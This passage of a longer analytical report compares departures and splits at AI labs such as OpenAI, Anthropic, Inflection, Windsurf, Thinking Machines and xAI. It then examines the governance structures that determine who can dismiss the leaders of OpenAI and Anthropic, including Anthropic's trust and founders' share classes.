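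The dispute seems to have strengthened researchers' support for Anthropic's position. Employees of rival labs signed a letter backing the company, and its own researchers reportedly made it harder for Anthropic to compromise with the Pentagon later. An outside opponent can unite people who disagree about other things, particularly when their employer is defending a principle that many of them joined to uphold.

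A concession would have tested the company's unity more. If Amodei had accepted autonomous weapons to win back the government's business, some researchers might have thought the company was abandoning its mission, while colleagues worried about customers or the listing might have welcomed the deal. The government could still cause such a split by offering to lift the designation if Anthropic changed its terms. Executives who favoured a settlement could then promise relief from the restrictions, but would have to persuade the researchers to stay.

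## Labs that split, emptied or survived departures

Anthropic's founders stayed together through the Pentagon dispute, but their company began as a split from OpenAI. Since then, other labs have split, lost their leaders to a larger firm, or lost many senior people and carried on. Five questions help compare these cases: what caused the departures, who left and what share of the staff they made up, where they found money and compute, what the old lab kept, and how both sides were doing about a year later.

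### Two splits over direction

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. It wrote that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" planned a project with less product development and more research, as quoted in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Contributors to the thread named Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and several others who left around the same time. At least eleven employees, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded or joined Anthropic, according to *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021).

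OpenAI probably had 120 to 150 employees then, so eleven people were 7% to 9% of its staff. They were a much larger share of the people who knew how to build a large language model. Both Amodeis had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time (Tech Brew, *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup*, 2021), and Brown was the first author of the paper that introduced it.

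The cause was a disagreement about direction, though most accounts of it come from the people who left. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not the reason. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to pursue your own with people you trust.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million investment that got Anthropic started. He had no data centres to offer, but in 2021 a new lab could rent the computing power it needed. A common outside estimate put the computing cost of training GPT-3 at less than $5 million, so the investment would have paid for many training runs of that size. At the SpaceX prices discussed earlier, a departing team in 2026 would need about $2.3 billion a year for 50,000 chips.

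OpenAI kept GPT-3, its first commercial product and Microsoft's backing after the split that created Anthropic. A year later it was well ahead, with a new model that wrote code, while Anthropic had published research but had no product to sell. But by November 2026, Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion and was one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. OpenAI survived the split easily, but the main harm came later, so comparing the two labs after only one year can miss it.

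Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted to dismiss Altman. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, left within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). The team studied how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it and made Jakub Pachocki chief scientist, according to Newsio (2024).

Leike said that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Sutskever did not publicly blame any particular conflict (Infobae), so his reasons are less certain. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Another co-founder, John Schulman, left for Anthropic that month, and only three of the eleven founders remained (Fortune, 2024).

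In September Mira Murati and two research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced on the same day that they were leaving, but said they had decided independently. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that month and raised $6.6 billion soon afterwards. The departures had badly weakened one specialist group but had not stopped the main research programme.

Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. It raised $1 billion by September and another $2 billion the following spring, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Google agreed to supply it with TPUs. Investors were paying mostly for Sutskever's reputation, since the company had about twenty employees and no product.

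Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025. After the company refused, its chief executive, Gross, left for Meta, and Sutskever took over. Nvidia said in July 2026 that it would invest $5 billion in the company, but Sutskever's plan was still unclear to outsiders in late November, according to Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor*. Sutskever has shown that a famous researcher can raise billions without joining a large firm, but not yet that he can use the money to build a competitive model.

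### How a hire-and-license deal works

In a hire-and-license deal, a large firm hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. The usual steps are:

1. The large firm negotiates with the founders about jobs and with the start-up's board about a licence.
2. It offers jobs to the founders and to the employees it most wants.
3. It pays the start-up for the licence, which is usually non-exclusive, and sometimes for a promise not to sue over the hiring.
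4. The start-up passes much of this money to its shareholders.
5. Those who stay behind get a new chief executive and keep the brand, the customers and the remaining cash.

The large firm avoids taking on the start-up's debts and hopes to avoid a long merger review. But Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, although it then cleared the deal.

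The licence money goes to shareholders, so investors, founders and long-serving employees get the most. An employee who joined eight months ago may have no vested shares and get nothing. Employees the large firm hires also get new pay packages, while those left behind hold shares in a company that has just lost its leaders.

### Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf

Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion, from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. But Pi earned little, and each new model would have cost more to train than the last. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the roughly 70 employees, though nobody reported a leadership dispute at Inflection.

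Bloomberg reported that Microsoft paid Inflection about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. If that split reflects what each part was worth, Inflection's right to sue over losing its team made up less than 5% of the price. But the companies may have divided the total for other reasons, and Microsoft might not have bought the licence without also getting the people. Inflection's investors reportedly got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in.

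A year later Inflection was selling customised chatbots to businesses, and its new chief executive had said it would no longer compete to build the most advanced models. Suleyman was running Microsoft's consumer AI products, which still depended mainly on OpenAI's models.

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built. In August 2024 they returned to Google with about 30 of the company's 130 employees. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid $2.7 billion, which bought out investors at about two and a half times the company's 2023 valuation. Employees also received cash for vested shares.

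Character.AI stayed in business with its app and most of its staff, but it gave up its ambition to build AGI and was no longer a frontier lab. A year later it had about 20 million monthly users and relied largely on other companies' open models, while Shazeer was helping to lead Gemini's development.

Windsurf made a coding tool and did not train frontier models, but its break-up gives a rare estimate of what a company is worth without its leaders. OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed in July 2025, about a month after Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude. Google immediately agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a licence and to hire about 40 people, including the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and his co-founder, Douglas Chen.

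TechCrunch reported that roughly half the money went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired. About 250 employees stayed behind, and many recent recruits expected to get nothing. Three days later Cognition, another coding company, agreed to buy what remained. It promised every employee a share of the proceeds and waived the vesting requirements. But within a month it had laid off 30 of them and offered buyouts to the rest.

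Cognition reportedly paid about $250 million for Windsurf, around 8% of the price OpenAI had earlier offered. In the invented bargaining example, owners who lost their team kept assets worth 20 out of 100, so Windsurf's owners may have been left with a share less than half as large. The comparison is rough, because Google had already licensed the technology and the remaining managers had to sell quickly. They could also offer a buyer a product, customers and 250 colleagues, which a lab that lost nearly all its staff could not.

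### Thinking Machines loses four co-founders

Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation from investors including Nvidia and AMD, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October.

Two more co-founders, Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz. According to Exame's *Executivos deixam startup de Mira Murati e retornam à OpenAI* (2026), Murati wrote that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph, its chief technology officer. Less than an hour later, OpenAI's Fidji Simo announced that she had hired him and said the move had been planned for weeks. It is therefore unclear how much of the cause was a dispute and how much was recruitment.

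Lilian Weng left for a different reason. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* that she left in July 2026 after months of severe illness and rejoined OpenAI, where she expected less pressure than at a start-up. With her departure, four of the six people usually described as Thinking Machines' co-founders had left.

The company kept working. On 15 July, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced the first model the company had trained from scratch. In November, the company released two successors. Xataka reports that the smaller one matched a popular Chinese open model of similar size in independent tests while using about a fifth as many active parameters, the numbers a model uses to produce each piece of text. It was still clearly weaker than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

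Murati's company produced its best work after Zoph and Metz had left. It had raised its money before the departures began, and Murati, whom investors had trusted with that money, stayed. But the company never led the field, so its survival doesn't show that a leading lab could lose most of its founders and stay ahead.

### xAI loses every founder except Musk

Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Six had left by 10 February 2026, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026), and the other five had left by the end of March, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026). The exits took longer than the three months given in Geo News' *Elon Musk lost every xAI cofounder*, because several founders had left much earlier.

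Some of the founders probably left because Musk wanted them to. SpaceX had just absorbed xAI when the departures accelerated, and Musk said that the reorganisation "required parting ways with some people". Geo News reports that the last co-founder to leave, Ross Nordeen, abruptly lost access to the company's systems.

Among the other founders, Greg Yang stepped back because of Lyme disease, and Igor Babuschkin left to start an investment firm. Tony Wu wrote about what "a small team armed with AIs" could now achieve. Vahid Kazemi, an employee but not a founder, complained of twelve-hour days and said that all the labs were "building the exact same thing".

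Musk said he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up". After SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, Musk told the new staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to Pearl's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (2026). The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that SpaceX's AI group later laid off about 60 people who had worked on its image and video generator.

SpaceX kept the data centres, the Grok models and enough money to hire again. xAI is therefore evidence that a lab can survive losing its founding researchers, but also that replacing them can be expensive. The Cursor purchase cost $60 billion, 22 times what Google paid in the Character.AI deal, although SpaceX also got a popular product and its customers. Musk was comparing xAI with Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of the lag may have existed before most of the founders left.

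### Departures that OpenAI absorbed

In June and July 2025, Meta hired at least ten OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT, and the three who set up OpenAI's Zurich office. The departures resulted from recruitment rather than a dispute. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something.

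OpenAI lost less than half a per cent of its roughly 3,000 employees to Meta. It raised researchers' pay and released GPT-5 in August. Meta had plenty of compute, but it made its offers to individuals, whereas Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI in November 2023. Most OpenAI employees had no offer from Meta and no reason to expect a mass departure.

A year later Meta was still recruiting from OpenAI, and three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, moved to Meta in April 2026. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counts them among at least eleven senior figures who left OpenAI between April and July. The table sorts ten of the eleven by their main stated or likely reason for leaving. It omits Clive Chan, an early member of the team designing OpenAI's own chips.

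| Main reason | Who left |
| --- | --- |
| Health | Fidji Simo, who became a part-time adviser |
| Family | Srinivas Narayanan, technology chief for business applications |
| OpenAI closed or cut back the project | Bill Peebles (Sora), Kevin Weil (science), Joanne Jang (OpenAI Labs) |
| Reorganisation of the safety teams | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems |
| Wish to work on safety outside a frontier lab | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist |
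| Recruitment by Meta | Peter Hoeschele, Shameez Hemani and Anuj Saharan (Stargate) |

Some of these reasons overlap. Peebles left after OpenAI closed Sora, and he wrote that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026). That reads as polite disagreement with OpenAI's cuts to side projects. The Stargate leaders left after OpenAI slowed its building plans, so Meta may have offered them more to build as well as more money.

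OpenAI could absorb most of these losses because few of the eleven worked on its main models. Weil's science team, for example, had only about ten people, who moved to the coding product, according to Mint's *Srinivas Narayanan, Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles* (2026). The eleven were also only about 0.25 per cent of the company's 4,500 employees. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and Xataka was still using an OpenAI model as a standard for comparing models in November.

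Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's former chief operating officer, also left in August to start a company, and Denise Dresser resigned as revenue chief two days after his announcement, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns* reported that Voss, whom Dresser had managed, resigned a week after Dresser left. Both women had come from Salesforce. Their resignations are the clearest sign of one departure leading to another, but they involved only two people, both in sales.

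OpenAI usually had someone ready to take over. When Sachin Katti, its head of compute, left in November to start something new, his deputy Uday Ruddarraju replaced him and Katti stayed on as an adviser, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that the company had divided its data-centre chief's job among three executives before he left.

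Infobae concludes that OpenAI is changing rather than collapsing, and its steady supply of new models supports this. But a company may manage well without some people in an ordinary year and still need them badly in a crisis. During the leadership dispute of November 2023, Lightcap contacted more than 40 important customers within 48 hours to stop them leaving, according to 智东西. In another dispute, someone else would have to win their trust.

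### What the broken labs had in common

Inflection and Character.AI stopped trying to build leading models, and Windsurf lost its independence. All three lost their chief executive along with a group of key staff. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and xAI kept their chief executives. Safe Superintelligence is a partial exception because it carried on after losing its chief executive, but it kept Sutskever, the person investors were backing.

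Funding also distinguishes most of the labs that emptied from those that survived departures. Inflection and Character.AI would have struggled to pay for several more generations of models. OpenAI had Microsoft and later many other investors, xAI had Musk and then SpaceX, and Thinking Machines had its $2 billion. A shortage of money may explain the first pattern, because founders who can't afford to compete have a good reason to take a job at a firm that can.

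Every break-up involved a rich sponsor, but a sponsor's interest was not enough to cause one. Meta approached people at OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, and all three labs continued to operate. The share of staff who left is also a poor predictor of whether a lab breaks up. Windsurf lost only about 14% of its staff but ended up as part of another company.

Disputes over direction appear mostly in the cases where the original lab survived. OpenAI kept its leader, compute and funding through the splits of 2021 and 2024. No such dispute was reported at the emptied companies. Their boards agreed to the deals and their investors were paid, so legal control still had some value, and the staff who left were not defying the owners.

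These cases therefore support the weak version of the fragility claim, most clearly at Windsurf, where the company sold for a small fraction of its earlier price after its leaders left. They cannot settle the strong version, because none of them involved a board that tried to keep a frontier lab going after most of its researchers had left against its wishes.

There are also only nine cases, and OpenAI is the old lab in four of them. Some people appear more than once, such as Schulman, who left OpenAI for Anthropic and then Anthropic for Thinking Machines. Famous cases are over-represented because the press doesn't report it when colleagues quietly persuade a founder to stay, or when a small lab closes after losing three good engineers. With so few cases, most of them at young companies in a fast-growing industry, the patterns are only suggestive.

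| Case | What set it off | Who left | Their money and compute | What the old lab kept | About a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2021 | Dispute over direction | At least 11 people, perhaps 7–9% of staff | $124 million and rented compute | GPT-3 and Microsoft's backing | OpenAI well ahead; Anthropic had no product |
| OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Disputes over safety; Sutskever's own reasons unclear | Sutskever, Leike and nearly half the long-term safety staff, to various employers | $3 billion for Sutskever's company, with Google's TPUs | Main research team, products and funding | OpenAI still leading; the new company had no product |
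| Inflection, 2024 | Cost of competing and Microsoft's offer | Most of about 70 staff | Microsoft | Brand, technology and some cash | Inflection sold business chatbots; Suleyman ran Microsoft's consumer AI |
| Character.AI, 2024 | Cost of competing and Google's offer | About 30 of 130 staff | Google | App, users and most staff | The app relied on others' models; Shazeer helped lead Gemini |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Failed sale to OpenAI | About 40 of 290 staff | Google | Product, customers and 250 staff | Windsurf belonged to Cognition |
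| Thinking Machines, 2025–26 | Recruitment, illness and a disputed exit | Four of six co-founders | Meta and OpenAI | Murati and the money already raised | Better models, but behind the leaders |
| xAI, 2024–26 | Reorganisation, illness and new ventures | All 11 co-founders except Musk | Rivals and new ventures | Musk, data centres and SpaceX's money | Behind by August 2026, and buying Cursor to catch up |
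| OpenAI and Meta, 2025 | Recruitment | At least 10 researchers, under 0.5% of staff | Meta | Nearly all its researchers | OpenAI still leading; Meta still recruiting from it |
| OpenAI, April–July 2026 | Closed projects, recruitment, health and other reasons | At least 11 senior figures, about 0.25% of staff | Meta for three of them | Main research team and compute | Still releasing leading models after five months |

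## Who can remove whom: governance at the main labs

A lab's charter and share classes determine who can dismiss the chief executive and who can replace the people with that power. Staff, partners and suppliers can then accept a dismissal or, as at OpenAI in 2023, try to reverse it.

| Lab | Who can dismiss its leader | Who can replace those people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors are mostly the same people |
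| Anthropic | The company's board | A trust for four of the seven seats; shareholders, led by the founders, for the other three |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board and, behind it, Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta's AI division | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody, without his consent |

### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business under it became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. New shares issued in 2026 will have reduced that percentage, but not the Foundation's control, which comes from a special class of stock. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group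 and can remove them. Microsoft had a slightly larger stake but no right to appoint or remove directors.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to accept the change, because they supervise charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set out the main terms in a statement of no objection. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director. OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before significantly changing its governance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar safety commitments and a promise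 that OpenAI would stay in the state.

If OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over safety, it would be on firmer legal ground than the directors of a normal company, because investors could not easily complain that it had ignored their profits. An attorney general would still have no vote on who runs OpenAI.

The boards of the Foundation and the company overlap almost completely, so a dismissed chief executive who turned to the Foundation would be appealing to mostly the same people. After Larry Summers resigned in November 2025, the Foundation had eight directors. All of them except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's seven-member board. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, so most members can still serve on both.

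With the boards of late 2025, four of the seven company directors could have dismissed Altman. If he had then asked the Foundation to replace them, the same four would have held half of its eight votes. Altman, the other two company directors and Kolter could have tied the vote but not won it, assuming the Foundation decides by simple majority. The overlap between the two boards therefore protects directors who dismiss a chief executive. But if the company's directors are too close to the chief executive to act, the Foundation's directors probably are too.

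Little of this would have changed the result in 2023, when the directors already had the legal power to remove Sam Altman. OpenAI's staff can still resign, and Amazon as well as Microsoft could now plausibly offer them compute. The board would probably be better prepared now, because its members include people who have run large organisations and they know that the 2023 attempt failed.

The jury's rejection of Musk's claims in May 2026 left this structure in place. OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 could change it again. Public investors would be unable to elect the board unless OpenAI persuaded the Foundation to give up some of its rights and the attorneys general did not object.

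### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic described its structure in its October prospectus as "novel", and it does separate powers that usually go together.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, staff and other shareholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | None |
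| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in the company. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

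The number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share varies with the number of Class A votes that can be cast on a decision. If 10 billion Class A votes could be cast, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 11.04 billion. The founders can therefore sell shares or issue new ones without losing their majority.

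The founders need this device because they own little of the company. Financial Express reports that each held between 241 million and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, including some options. Each stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, but the seven together held only about 13% of the shares outstanding. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei's 2% is among the smallest stakes held by any founder and chief executive who has taken a company public in recent decades.

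The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share. Any four of them can therefore direct its votes, and Amodei does not control it. Some decisions need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that summarised the final prospectus. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes normally follow the split among Class A shareholders, who then decide the matter. A tie is impossible when all seven founders vote yes or no, but it can happen if one of them leaves or abstains.

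Parts of the design have precedents. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) compares the founders' voting control with that at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose three founders hold just under half of the votes through a similar arrangement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds the New York Times, where a family trust holds most of a class of stock that elects about 70% of the company's directors. The family has a financial stake in the paper, but Anthropic's trustees gain nothing if the share price rises.

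### If Anthropic's board dismissed Dario Amodei

During OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Under the current rules, Anthropic's directors could dismiss their chief executive, but the founders would have far more formal power to respond than Altman had.

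The trust could not dismiss Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can only elect and remove directors. If the trustees wanted him gone and the directors they had chosen refused to dismiss him, the trustees could replace those directors with others who would. That would take time and be hard to keep secret.

On a full board of seven, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss him. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post about the rules before the listing, counted only six directors in early October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi,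 whom preferred shareholders had elected.

With six directors, a vote could end three to three. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal. If he could not vote at all, the three directors elected by the trust could have won by three votes to two. The trust's control of the board was therefore less secure than its right to four seats implied, and depended on whether the chief executive could vote on his own dismissal, which lawyers would have disputed.

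If Anthropic's board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he would probably remain a director. Directors of a Delaware company can dismiss an executive, but they cannot remove one another from the board. That power belongs to shareholders. The trust has no say over Amodei's seat, and the founders' shares carry a majority of the votes that decide it. He could still attend board meetings, ask for documents and argue for his return. Altman, by contrast, lost his seat on OpenAI's board the same day he lost his job.

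The founders could also block a merger or a sale of nearly all the company's assets, the obvious options for a board that was losing staff. Either normally needs the approval of shareholders with a majority of the votes, which four founders could refuse. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic within two days of dismissing Altman. Anthropic's directors could hold similar talks, but a buyer would know that the founders had to agree.

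Amazon and Google have no vote on this, but they could offer jobs to Anthropic's staff. SpaceX will soon be free to end its compute contract with Anthropic. Anthropic's 5,300 employees could resign, but they would lose their unvested shares.

The other founders would probably decide the outcome. If all six opposed Amodei's dismissal, the board would have the legal right to run Anthropic but would face founders who had worked together for a decade, controlled shareholder votes and could take many researchers with them. The board might last longer than OpenAI's did, since Anthropic has enough cash to hire replacements, but it would have no easy way to end the conflict. If four founders supported the dismissal, Amodei would lose the protection of the Class F share. Staff would also see that people they trusted had examined the evidence and agreed with the board, an assurance nobody at OpenAI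 could give its staff in 2023.

That makes Anthropic's structure more resistant than OpenAI's to a hasty dismissal, but it doesn't make the company less likely to break apart once the founders have split into two camps. Three founders on the losing side could leave with their teams, and their combined reputation might attract a sponsor faster than Amodei could alone.

### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

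Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. If he is right, a board majority chosen by the trustees holds power only as long as either the founders or most of the staff tolerate it.

His summary of the rule gives no percentages, and the figures in circulation come from earlier versions of the charter. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on Longterm Wiki, a reference site whose entries an AI model checks, changing the trust's powers required 85% of the voting power from November 2025. The earlier threshold was 75%, according to an entry that the site rated only partly correct. Both versions also allowed the change with large majorities of the founders' own shares and of the preferred shares.

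loops reached a different conclusion about the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026, finding nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter did allow the trust's stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent. On this reading, any means of abolishing the trust had to be in the trust agreement, a separate document that was then private. Either the September amendment removed the older route or the two sources understood the same clauses differently.

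If Anthropic kept the 85% threshold under the new share classes and counted the founders' share at its full 50.1%, the founders would need another 34.9 points from the 49.9 that Class A shareholders hold, or 70% of those votes. Large funds could stop them. If the rule instead required four of the seven founders and half of the employees voting their Class E shares, outside investors would have no say, and the founders could probably get the votes they needed within weeks of an unpopular dismissal. At OpenAI, 97% of the staff signed the letter supporting Altman.

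The procedure for overruling the trust could matter as much as the percentage of votes required. Under Delaware law, a company's board normally has to propose a change to the charter before shareholders can vote on it. Directors elected by the trust would be unlikely to propose abolishing it. If overruling the trust requires such a vote, they could delay or prevent the vote. If the charter or the trust agreement already gives founders and employees the right to overrule the trust, they would not need the board's help. Founders who controlled the general vote could also fill the other three board seats with allies, but the four directors elected by the trust could still outvote them.

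Even a quick procedure would be slower than resignations. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice for a shareholder meeting, and OpenAI's crisis lasted five days. Employees might wait for a vote if they expected to win it, which would give both sides time to negotiate. Or they might resign at once because they did not want to work for the interim managers even for a month.

### When the founders leave

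The founders' power has no expiry date, unlike the extra votes at some listed companies, which lapse after seven or ten years. But it ends if too few founders remain. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a 450-day transition begins if the founders' company has fewer than three founders as members for 90 consecutive days. At the end of the transition, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment.

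The process would start only once five of the seven founders had gone, and would then take 540 days, or about a year and a half. On the published descriptions, the Class F share keeps its votes during that time, so the two remaining founders could direct 50.1% of the general vote. If they disagreed, the votes would follow those of Class A shareholders. A return within the first 90 days would stop the process. The long transition gives everyone time to adapt when founders retire or die, but in a fracture it could leave a great deal of power with two people whose closest colleagues had just left.

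It therefore matters what counts as leaving. Business Standard, relaying a pre-filing report by The Information, wrote that the arrangement would last as long as three founders kept a minimum number of shares. If shareholding is the only condition, a founder who resigned to start a competitor could still vote on Anthropic's affairs, and Amodei would keep his vote among the founders even if he were dismissed. Libnanews refers to "eligible" founders and Financial Express to "continuing" ones, which suggests that the final rules require more than shares. But if they require employment, a board could reduce the number of qualifying founders by dismissing them.

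Once the Class F share is gone, the trust keeps its four seats, and Class A shareholders elect the other three directors and decide general matters. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors would face election each year. Companies used to adopt this system to discourage hostile takeovers. A buyer with most of the shares could not replace the whole board at one meeting, and could never replace the trust's directors by an ordinary vote.

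Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust loses its stock. If someone with no commitment to the company's mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". This is a weak safeguard because the purpose is broad, directors have wide discretion in balancing it against profit, and a hostile owner of the share could choose four of them.

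### Is the trust powerless?

Critics have doubted the trust's power since Anthropic created it in 2023. Their main argument was based on Anthropic's own disclosure that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe but did not publish the trust agreement. Amazon and Google had invested billions, and outsiders did not know how close their votes might bring a coalition to the required supermajority. One critic imagined an investor buying enough shares to remove the trustees' power, installing managers who cared only about profit, and then selling the shares at a gain.

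Defenders replied that new institutions need some remedy against trustees who behave badly. They also thought the threshold was high enough to prevent abuse, since rival companies, employees and founders would all have to agree. Critics also complained that the trust was slow to fill the board seats it was entitled to. This was harder to answer, because the seat Kreps left in May was still empty in October, with the listing only weeks away.

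The prospectus removed the fears about Amazon and Google, at least while they hold non-voting Class N stock. Each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, or at least 1.2 billion shares. Those shares generally become voting Class A stock if Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. But the threat from an outside raider has largely gone, because even an investor who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote while the founders kept theirs.

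Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and finds no founders' share in the first, which left control with the trust. Anthropic added the share in a later draft. The change suggests that the founders did not want to depend on trustees once outside shareholders arrived. They could reasonably argue that they needed protection from those shareholders, but the share also increased the threat from inside the company by making the founders the trust's strongest possible opponents.

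UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the interests of the trust, the founders' company and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders. They may also differ from one another. If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, the trust's directors could vote to delay it. The founders' best response would then be to overrule the trust, so the missing percentages are the most important unresolved part of the old criticism.

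A body with the power to remove people may also not use it. Mowshowitz thinks that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, whom it chose for the board, fit that description because they have far more experience of running large organisations than of AI research. They might be slow to recognise a technical danger that divided Anthropic's researchers. But if they decided to dismiss someone, they would probably handle it better than OpenAI's directors did, because they know how to check an accusation, find a successor and talk to investors.

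Anthropic has also put Narasimhan and Liddell on a board committee for safety and risk. Committees that nominate directors normally consist of independent directors, but Anthropic has used its status as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She is the chief executive's sister and will help choose some of the directors who would judge him, though the trust still decides who fills its own four seats.

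According to Fortune's (2026) report on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, only three companies have put guardians of a mission above investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's, the only one outside AI, offers little reassurance. It got an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2025 Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism. The board could sue but could not reinstate him, because Unilever employed him.

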